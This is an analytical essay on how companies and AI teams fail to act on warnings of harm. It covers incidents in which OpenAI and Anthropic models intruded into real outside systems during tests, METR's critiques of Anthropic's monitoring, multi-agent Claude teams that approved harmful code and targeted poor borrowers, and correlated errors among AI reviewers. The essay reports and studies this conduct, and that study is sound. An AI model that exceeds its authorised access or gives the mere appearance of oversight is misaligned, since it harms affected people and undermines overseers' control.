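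The next delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI's security team knew about the breach for at least 29 days before the company told Australia. OpenAI may have been confirming details, sorting through other cases from the same review or taking legal advice, but it could have sent a short warning while that work continued. A website's owner needs to know about a break-in quickly because others could use the same weakness.

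OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. It explained that OpenAI's model had run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, a statement that EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) also reports. The government then took more than a week to tell the prime minister's office, so OpenAI isn't to blame for the whole three-month delay.

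Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected. The government's public announcement, covered in Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), came two weeks after OpenAI's email. During those two weeks, government staff worried in their messages that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Two days after Coker's article, NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made a further disclosure and was still reviewing what it had found.

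### An intrusion that Anthropic's first search missed

Anthropic was slower to detect a problem in at least one case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

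Anthropic found three of the intrusions by searching about 141,000 transcripts and announced them on July 30, 2026. The search had missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Staff found a fourth intrusion in them, from January. At least six months had passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about it, compared with less than two months for the Medicare breach at OpenAI.

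METR's involvement helped before METR had reviewed anything, because having to hand over records made Anthropic look at them again. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four intrusions and nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring, but it relies on one Claude model recognizing misconduct by another, and the two could share a blind spot. A person could test for this by reading a random sample of the transcripts Claude had cleared.

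Anthropic also changed its explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who says the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later revised that account. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and carried on with their tasks. It found no attempt at concealment.

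The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why it continued after there were signs that it had. If the first explanation had held up, Anthropic could have corrected a setting and left the model's training alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since agreed that the letter could have been handled better.

### METR's review of the risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The company concluded that the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

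Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capability does protect against catastrophic harm, but that protection weakens as the models improve.

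Anthropic was itself quite cautious about its safeguards. A main claim of its *Risk Report* (2026) is that catastrophic harm from unknown misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The company also listed the possibilities that its models have stronger hidden abilities, or recognize tests more often, than it believes. So the company and its reviewers agreed on the level of risk but disagreed about how much the evidence could support.

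Jurkovic and colleagues had read an internal version of the report containing examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have formed too favorable a view of the monitoring, and couldn't have known by how much.

Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic did disclose a case in which agents had run unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Readers therefore know that monitoring failed at least once, but they might have learned how well it usually works from the withheld examples.

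Jurkovic and colleagues called the review "relatively lightweight". It relied solely on the internal report, so they could not check Anthropic's claims against the underlying records. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. Anthropic's comments led METR to make minor wording changes and improve some of its methodology, but METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting out criticism it could have stopped. It has also agreed to give METR much wider access in future.

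METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict earlier in the year, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on a different danger, that a model might automate research and development. Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of its staff. METR found that the summary had counted one missing answer as a "no", and it thought the survey was too small and loosely worded to show much anyway. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed only because other evidence, including METR's own tests, had appeared since.

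One miscounted answer looks more like carelessness than suppression. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report after METR's review, as an outside check should work. But in both reviews, METR accepted a reassuring conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. A reader who saw only the conclusion would not have known about those objections.

### Private estimates and public ones

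Anthropic's August report also covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic publicly called the gain significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

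This resembles Meta's published figure for problematic use, which was correct but incomplete. Anthropic's public wording was also compatible with its central estimate of 1.97, which is only slightly below two. But the public version omitted the possibility, included in the private report, that Anthropic had already passed two. Readers who were told "not yet" would reasonably conclude that Anthropic knew it was below that level.

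That doubt matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR had far better access for this work than for the misalignment review but could publish less of what it saw. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

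This is a better reason than Philip Morris had for withholding DeNoble's paper. Details of how to speed up AI research could help competitors and make everyone's models more dangerous sooner. But a company could give the same reason for withholding a finding that was merely embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. METR could at least state when a redaction affected its conclusions and describe roughly what was missing, which is more than readers of a company's own report usually get.

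Some critics don't trust METR to make that judgment either. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's reviews are blunt, which is some evidence that these ties haven't stopped it from speaking out. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, and this complaint is harder to answer. METR can tell the public that a safety argument is weak, but it can't hold back a model until the argument improves.

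### People who left

OpenAI faces a more direct claim that it held back unfavorable research. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham had left the company after telling colleagues that its economic research team was under pressure to act as an advocate for OpenAI. Other people told the magazine that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. Jason Kwon, a senior executive, had written to staff that a company responsible for putting AI into the world should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects. Kwon's position doesn't require suppressing findings, and no specific study has come to light that would show whether OpenAI suppressed any.

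The best-known resignation is Jan Leike's. He co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control future, more powerful AI. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right that the company had much more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but his complaint hurt his standing somewhat with a powerful former employer, and internal records could confirm or refute his claim about computing power.

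Anthropic has lost safety staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team there, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, he wrote about how hard it is to let values govern actions, including inside the organization. He named no release or decision that he opposed, so the letter is weak evidence of any particular failure.

In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei generally answers critics by saying that Anthropic has made sacrifices for safety. He cites its delay of the Mythos model, its strict filters against biological weapons and its support for state regulation when that was politically risky. The delay is the most relevant example because it shows that the company can hold back a product. Calvin's list, on the other hand, includes Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Amodei defends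 that change as necessary for flexibility. It may be, but staff who think a model is unsafe can no longer point to a promise that would require the company to wait.

Former employees can also face a financial penalty for speaking. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Like DeNoble's secrecy agreement with Philip Morris, the terms gave anyone who signed a reason to keep quiet. OpenAI dropped them after they became public, and Altman said he was embarrassed by them.

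## Does sharing a duty weaken it? Experiments with people and with teams of AI agents

Kokotajlo expected to pay heavily for the freedom to criticize OpenAI, and that kind of cost explains a lot of silence inside companies. But an employee with nothing to lose may keep quiet because a colleague seems just as able to speak up. This is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to feel and do less when others share the duty to act. It may have affected the opioid trade and the departments at Meta that approved the chatbot rules. Company records can't show whether it did, because salaries, bosses and targets could also have influenced the people involved. Researchers can test for the effect in experiments by changing only the number of people who share a duty.

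### A seizure over the intercom

In 1964 the New York Times reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese from their apartments without helping her or calling the police. Later researchers questioned this account, but it led the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané to ask whether the presence of other witnesses makes people less likely to help.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students, mostly women, in separate rooms to discuss personal problems over an intercom. The other voices each student heard were recordings, including that of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures. Later he stammered and choked, said he was going to die, and fell silent. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room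 and report the emergency.

| Other listeners the student believed were present | Number of students | Reported by the end of the seizure | Average response time | Chance that someone in such a group reports by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the chance that one person acts and n is the number of people. With five listeners this is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 percent. Each student was much less likely to act in a larger group, but the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the seizure hardly changed.

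The help would have come later, though. After 45 seconds, about half the lone listeners had acted, but nobody in the largest groups had. Delay matters during a seizure, and it also mattered at Fleet Farm, which kept selling to Horton while an employee's question went unanswered.

The students who stayed in their rooms were worried about the young man. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether he was all right. They also said that knowing others were listening had not affected what they did, but the results contradict this. An employer therefore can't learn much by asking reviewers whether they rely on their colleagues.

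### Emergencies that look like emergencies

The effect has held up well. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. Roughly, if half of people would help when alone, a little over a third would help with others present.

The effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous. In one experiment, described in The Psychologist, participants saw a man start to get violent with a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50 percent of people who were alone went to help, compared with 6 percent of those sitting with someone else. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 percent. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognize a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, which makes them more likely to help.

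Corporate harm is usually more ambiguous. An opioid reviewer saw an order for cough syrup on a screen, and OpenAI's testers felt that a chatbot's tone was off. If ambiguity strengthens the effect, offices should be especially prone to it. But the effect was also weaker among people who knew each other, as colleagues usually do.

Psychologists also disagree about the cause. Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) argue that other bystanders increase a person's distress, which leads to freezing and avoidance. That could explain why one student was still in her room, trembling, when the experimenter came in after six minutes. It does not explain well why a company took no action for years, so if Hortensius and de Gelder are right, we can learn less about companies from the classic experiments than it seems.

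### Why someone usually steps in

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues analyzed security camera footage of 219 unstaged public arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. At least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would help by about 10 percent.

This finding is compatible with diffusion of responsibility. On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most bystanders did not help in a typical conflict, although at least one almost always did. Philpot and colleagues did not test whether each person would have been more likely to help alone. Their result is about the group, and a larger group can contain more helpers even when each member is less willing to help.

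Philpot and colleagues counted a calming gesture as an intervention in their 91 percent figure, and their footage came from busy city centers with many bars. The footage had no sound, so they may have missed people who helped by speaking.

People who intervene may also fail. When a Minneapolis police officer knelt on George Floyd's neck in 2020, bystanders pleaded with the officers to stop, but the bystanders had no authority over them and Floyd died. The companies' records show many people in a similar position. Klebs asked whether to stop selling, Heylings asked for more emetic, and five teams at Meta asked for private accounts. Diffusion of responsibility may explain why more of their colleagues didn't join them, but it can't explain why their warnings failed.

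Having more people present sometimes helps an intervention succeed. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* cites camera research in which bystanders were better at calming violence when the group was larger and they coordinated their efforts, which the students in Darley and Latané's experiment couldn't do.

### When checking is somebody's job

Unlike a bystander, who comes across an emergency by chance, a reviewer or guard has a duty to look for one. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear plants. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could make a plant less secure.

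Sagan gave three reasons. The first is common-mode error, also called common-cause failure. An extra guard may share the others' weaknesses or, worse, be secretly working for the thieves. The second is social shirking, which is diffusion of responsibility among people whose job is to check. Each guard may watch less carefully because another guard is watching too. The third is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel better protected. ICI did something somewhat similar when it used the emetic to argue against tighter limits on paraquat.

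These reasons explain why extra guards might fail but don't prove that they do. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. But a simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions about how guards behave.

Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, described other ways that expanding a guard force could weaken it, such as making guards feel less like valued members of a team. Interviews and other sources gave some evidence that such effects had occurred at American plants. But Bunn also pointed out that none of these arguments rules out a substantial benefit from more guards, as Sagan acknowledged. The arguments show that a plant's managers need to think about what the new guards will do.

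Attacks on nuclear plants are too rare for anyone to directly compare the results of different guard forces. But researchers can give teams of AI agents the same job dozens of times and change only how each team divides the work.

### AI teams that produced worse answers than one agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents running on the same model across 12 tasks. In each task, a more profitable answer tended to be more harmful. Ten tasks involved writing a consulting proposal and were based on conduct that US regulators had penalized, such as discriminatory lending. The other two involved writing software, one program to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

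AI models graded the proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics, using principles from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The researchers didn't need AI models to grade the programs, because they could count the false articles the programs recommended and the sepsis cases the programs missed.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. They also refused more requests, and refusals scored high, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also preferred the single agents' work, rating it 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the teams' work.

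In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from customers who took longer to repay their loans, many of whom were poor or from minority communities. A single agent refused to help target them and proposed fairer loans. A team of agents proposed finding customers in zip codes with household incomes below $45,000 and planned documents to defend the practice to regulators.

The news task shows how dividing work can lead to harm that no agent intended. One team's documentation listed minimizing misinformation as a goal, but another agent's code ranked articles higher if they seemed more likely to be false. Of the 50 articles the code recommended, 88 percent were misinformation, compared with 20 percent for a single agent. The code looks like a mistake, since the same ranking would make sense for choosing which articles a fact-checker should read first. An agent responsible for the whole program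 would have had a better chance of noticing that the code conflicted with the goal.

Shen and colleagues also found agents that noticed problems and failed to correct them. In the consulting teams, some agents raised ethical concerns, but their colleagues ignored them and stopped including them in emails. In a software team, one agent asked another to approve a method that maximized misinformation. The second agent had written a more balanced method but approved this one anyway. Reviewers tended to run existing tests and sign off, which the researchers describe as "the appearance of oversight without its substance".

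The gap depended heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same in the news task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. Shen and colleagues therefore show that a team can behave worse than its members would alone, but they don't show that teams generally do.

### Why naming one agent helped

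Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, ran a follow-up study on five Claude models to try to find the cause. Several of the researchers had worked on the earlier study, so the two are not fully independent. In their basic software team, one manager divided the job into eight parts, and eight coders each wrote one part. The coders could not message one another.

The sepsis program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, and no team could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the 95 percent goal meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, even with no unnecessary treatment. Each team therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

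Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and one and five points for the remaining two. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer could not have predicted a team's behavior by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on another task.

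To look for diffusion of responsibility, Srinivasan and colleagues had a Claude model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix the problem. Teams did these things less often. Agents that saw harm sometimes said that another agent should deal with it, explained it away, or carried on.

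Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviors shrank the difference to four points. In this statistical sense, diffusion of responsibility accounts for 84 percent of the sepsis gap. Most of the reduction came from the last behavior, trying to fix the problem.

The 84 percent figure is tentative. The researchers randomly assigned agents to work alone or in a team, so the team structure did cause the gap. But they did not assign the testing and fixing, which may partly reflect other differences between the runs. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviors accounted for only 16 percent of the gap, which could be due to chance.

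Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. The table shows how much some of these changes improved safety over the basic team, averaged across models. One point means 1 percent more cases caught for sepsis, or 1 percent less misinformation among the recommended articles for news.

| Arrangement | Sepsis gain (points) | News gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |
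| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Written safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The effect of group chat varied widely around the average. In the sepsis task, group chat closed most of the gap for Mythos Preview but none of it for Opus 4.6. The chat let coders raise problems and work out how their parts fitted together, but it didn't make any of them responsible for testing the finished program.

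Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help either, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Their analysis of testing and fixing did not include the review teams, so the reason is less certain. One likely reason is that reviewers approved one part at a time, and a program can still send sick patients home when each of its eight parts is acceptable on its own.

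The safety lead was one of the eight coders, had to make sure the finished program was safe, and could change any file to do so. In another arrangement, every coder was personally responsible for the whole system's safety and was told to fix any problem, whoever had caused it, but this didn't close the sepsis gap. Agents in both arrangements were told to care about safety and to act outside their own part of the work, so the contrast is good evidence that naming one agent mattered.

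A third arrangement required coders to report safety concerns to the manager, who would decide what to do, but this also failed to close the gap. The coders were in a similar position to Klebs or Heylings, who could report a problem but had to wait for someone else to act. Reporting also can't help with a problem that no coder has looked for.

The safety document, in which the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the job, instead led the coders to make more cautious choices. They were no more likely to test the program or notice harm. This may be why the document and the lead worked best together. In the news task, the lead achieved very little alone.

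More caution is not always better. In the sepsis task, teams with both the lead and the document wrote programs that caught more cases than a single agent's. But a program can get a perfect safety score by treating every patient, including the healthy ones, just as a distributor can avoid suspicious opioid sales by refusing every order. Anyone appointing a safety lead would therefore also need to measure unnecessary treatment.

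### Division of work or imitation of people

Some of the agents overlooked harm outside their own assignment, approved work they had reason to question and stopped writing to colleagues who objected, even though they had no salaries to protect and no lawyers editing their reports. Dividing a job can therefore weaken responsibility even without the personal pressures that employees face. Those pressures may still have mattered at Philip Morris or Meta, but removing them might not be enough.

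The agents may also have been imitating people. Developers train language models on human writing, which includes many examples of people saying that a task isn't their responsibility. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* similarly argues that human-like behavior in groups of AI agents may come from how people design and train them, rather than from the nature of machines.

Shen and colleagues partially tested this by giving the single agent a list of the consultancy's roles and asking it to simulate a staff discussion before writing its proposal. It still behaved more ethically than the team, so simulating the discussion was not enough to produce the harm. However, the single agent could see the whole task, while a real team member might see only the financial projections.

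Obedience is another possible explanation. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrote other people's files whenever it disagreed with them would also be dangerous. A coder that ignored the rest of the program may have been doing exactly what the manager asked.

Darley and Latané changed only how many other people a student believed were listening. The AI studies changed the number of agents and also gave each one a smaller job, so they can't separate the effect of having colleagues from the effect of seeing less. A researcher could separate the two by giving one agent the entire sepsis task and telling it, falsely, that eight others were also responsible for the program's safety. If it then tested the program less often than an agent that believed it was working alone, a narrow assignment could not explain the difference.

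## What the cases share, where they differ, and how far they apply to AI

In the experiments with AI teams, researchers could hold most conditions fixed. In the company cases, secrecy, pay, rank and fear acted together, so we can only compare the cases and see which causes were present in each. Each row below describes one episode from a case, and the last column gives the time between the row's two dates.

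| Case | Who knew | Who had the job of checking | Who could stop it | What happened to objections | What changed the practice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris: nicotine research | DeNoble's group, research managers, some executives | Managers and lawyers who reviewed papers | Executives in New York | The company made DeNoble withdraw his paper (1983), then closed his laboratory | DeNoble testified to Congress (1994) | 11 years |
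| ICI and Syngenta: paraquat emetic | Toxicologists and some managers | The same toxicologists, and regulators | Product managers and regulators | Heylings's manager partly agreed (1990), but the standard product stayed the same | Syngenta decided to stop making paraquat, citing competition (2026) | 36 years |
| Walgreens: oxycodone in Florida | Pharmacists, warehouse staff, executives | Pharmacists and warehouse staff | Pharmacists, managers, the DEA | Large shipments continued despite a police chief's letters (from November 2010) | The DEA suspended the warehouse's registration (2012) | 1 to 2 years |
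| Practice Fusion: pain alert | Staff at both companies | The chief medical officer and each prescribing doctor | Either company | A lawyer considered a pause (December 2016), but the alert kept running | Practice Fusion withdrew the alert (spring 2019) | Over 2 years |
| Meta: private accounts for teenagers | Researchers, several departments, executives | Well-being and policy staff | Senior executives | Leadership postponed the proposal (late 2019), then rejected it | Meta introduced Teen Accounts (late 2024) | 5 years |
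| OpenAI: flattering ChatGPT update | Some testers, vaguely | Testers and automated tests | Unnamed people who approved the release | OpenAI released the update anyway (April 2025) | Staff restored the old version (April 2025) | Days |

These times depend on the starting point. Counting from 1976, when Chevron's toxicologist questioned the dose of emetic, would make the paraquat row 50 years. The times vary widely either way, and the clarity of the warning doesn't explain the difference. Heylings gave the more precise warning, yet his company didn't change the standard product for decades, while OpenAI reversed its update within days.

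How difficult or damaging a correction would be better fits how long it took. OpenAI had an old version ready to restore. Meta expected to lose 2.2 percent of its daily teenage users, and Philip Morris stood to weaken its defense in court. Six cases are too few to establish this pattern, but it would be worth testing on others.

### Causes that recur, and a case without each

Five causes recur across the cases: divided knowledge, shared incentives, objections without authority, the departure of dissenters, and company control of research. Each is missing from at least one case in which the harm still continued.

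Philip Morris divided knowledge by forbidding DeNoble to discuss his rat research with colleagues. DeNoble testified that his managers also had him review outside reports on addiction as if he were an academic with no inside information, because they wanted a response ready for public use that contained nothing from the company's own research center. At Meta, by contrast, the departments that debated private accounts shared information about both the danger to teenagers and the forecast loss of users, but they still lost the argument.

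Shared incentives were clearest at Walgreens, where pharmacy managers' bonuses depended on prescriptions sold. Chiu and colleagues also found company emails from 1997 about stores that planned to stock up to eight times as many narcotics and tell the area's heaviest prescribers about it. One email listed as an advantage that a doctor's prescriptions would go to "a pharmacist less likely to question his/her prescribing habits", though such questioning was the check a pharmacist was meant to provide. As far as the admitted facts show, the doctors who used Practice Fusion's software had no such stake, because the kickback went to the software company.

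Klebs, Heylings and Meta's well-being researchers could object to decisions but not make them. AmerisourceBergen's reviewers could reject orders themselves, yet they released tens of thousands with almost no justification.

People who object often leave, as DeNoble did after Philip Morris closed his laboratory and as Leike did at OpenAI. Each departure leaves the company with one less critic, but it may result from the company's failure to listen rather than cause it. Heylings stayed at ICI and its successors for another 18 years, and the standard product didn't change.

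Finally, a company that controls research can keep outsiders from building on it. Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine* quotes Jack Henningfield, the government scientist DeNoble had sent a draft to, as saying that the withdrawal set the field back at least six years. Canadian researchers did similar work only after that delay. Control of research mattered much less in the opioid trade, where the order records were enough to show, without an experiment, that one store was buying far too much.

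So none of the five causes was necessary for harm to continue, and a company that removed only one of them would still have no guarantee of oversight. Each cause's contribution is harder to judge because the causes usually occurred together.

### How five reviewers can fail as one

Nuclear engineers have long had to deal with backups that fail together. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* gives the example of two pressure relief valves that both failed to open because someone had set their trigger pressure too high. The second valve added no protection, and anyone who had multiplied the two valves' separate failure rates would have thought the plant safer than it was.

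The same mistake is easy to make with people. Suppose a company has five reviewers, and each catches a certain kind of harm 60 percent of the time. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative and describe no real company.) Each reviewer therefore misses it 40 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, so that one person's miss makes another's no more likely, we can multiply:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.01

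All five miss the harm about 1 percent of the time.

Now suppose that a common cause blinds all five in 30 percent of cases, perhaps because nobody sends them the injury data. In the other 70 percent of cases, each reviewer catches the harm six times out of seven. Each one's overall rate is 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6, exactly as before. But all five miss the harm whenever the common cause is present, and very occasionally when it isn't:

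0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)⁵ ≈ 0.30004

The harm now gets past everyone 30 percent of the time, almost thirty times as often as before. An employer who tested the reviewers separately would find that each catches 60 percent of the harm in both situations. To tell the two situations apart, the employer would have to give all five reviewers the same cases and count how often they all miss the harm.

Better training may not help either. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that making each component more reliable does not necessarily reduce the share of failures with a common cause. Reviewers with more training would probably catch more of what they can see, but they still wouldn't have the injury data.

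Even a reviewer who catches the harm has to get someone to act. In the earlier example of five independent reviewers, if managers act on only one objection in five, the chance that each reviewer both notices the harm and gets it stopped is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The chance that all five fail to stop it is 0.88⁵, or about 53 percent, even though at least one reviewer objects in 99 percent of cases.

That calculation is optimistic because it assumes each objection has a separate chance of success. At Meta, five teams wanted to launch private accounts in August 2020, and leadership made one decision about all of them. If a manager makes a single decision and heeds the objectors one time in five, however many there are, the harm gets through 1 − (0.99 × 0.2) of the time, or about 80 percent.

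| Assumption | Harm passes five reviewers | Harm passes ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes, and any objection stops the harm | 1% | 0.01% |
| A common cause blinds everyone in 30% of cases | 30% | 30% |
| Independent mistakes, and each objection has a separate one-in-five chance | 53% | 28% |
| Independent mistakes, and one manager heeds objectors one time in five | 80% | 80% |

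A company under pressure to improve oversight can easily hire five more reviewers. They help a great deal if reviewers make mistakes independently and any single objection stops the harm, and somewhat if each objection is considered separately. They don't help if reviewers lack the data they need or a manager has already decided what to do.

### AI reviewers also make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use AI models to check other models' work, and researchers can measure how often these reviewers make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of short statements related to each other, for example whether one followed from the other. Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected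 number would have been less than one.

Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes with the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding models at the same correlation could not raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Some of the shared mistakes may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, though Kohli found that item difficulty explained little of the panel's shortfall. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task, in which ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

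Using models from different developers is an obvious remedy, but it may do less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model wrongly accepts 20 percent of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept a false claim 9.8 percent of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent. In this example, making the models more accurate helps more than making their errors less correlated.

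Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they used simple classifiers to read the judgments of 15 models from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that rate rose slightly.

They also found a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that models share some mistakes. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share a mistake. In the worst results, 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the contradictions alone could prove that at least 11 percent were. But the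 test can't detect a shared mistake when both models accept only the false claim, because this looks the same as agreeing on the true one.

People seem to vary more than AI models. On Kohli's tasks, human annotators provided the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These models are no longer the newest, but the problem may not fade as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more errors in common.

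A person is likely to make different mistakes from the model, which is a good reason to keep a human in the loop. But an employer can easily lose this advantage by giving every reviewer the same incomplete file, the same bonus and the same software recommendation to start from.

### What lawsuits leave out

We can't tell from the archives how often insiders succeed. If staff in many companies give 1,000 serious warnings and lawsuits later expose ten that managers ignored, the archives will contain ten failures and no successes, whether managers heeded 900 of the warnings or only 100. We could therefore find six cases of ignored warnings even if companies usually listen.

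This selection also weakens any claim about causes. Lawyers edit research and growth teams resist safety measures at companies that nobody has sued too, perhaps just as often. To show that these practices lead to harm, we would need to find them less often at companies that acted on their warnings.

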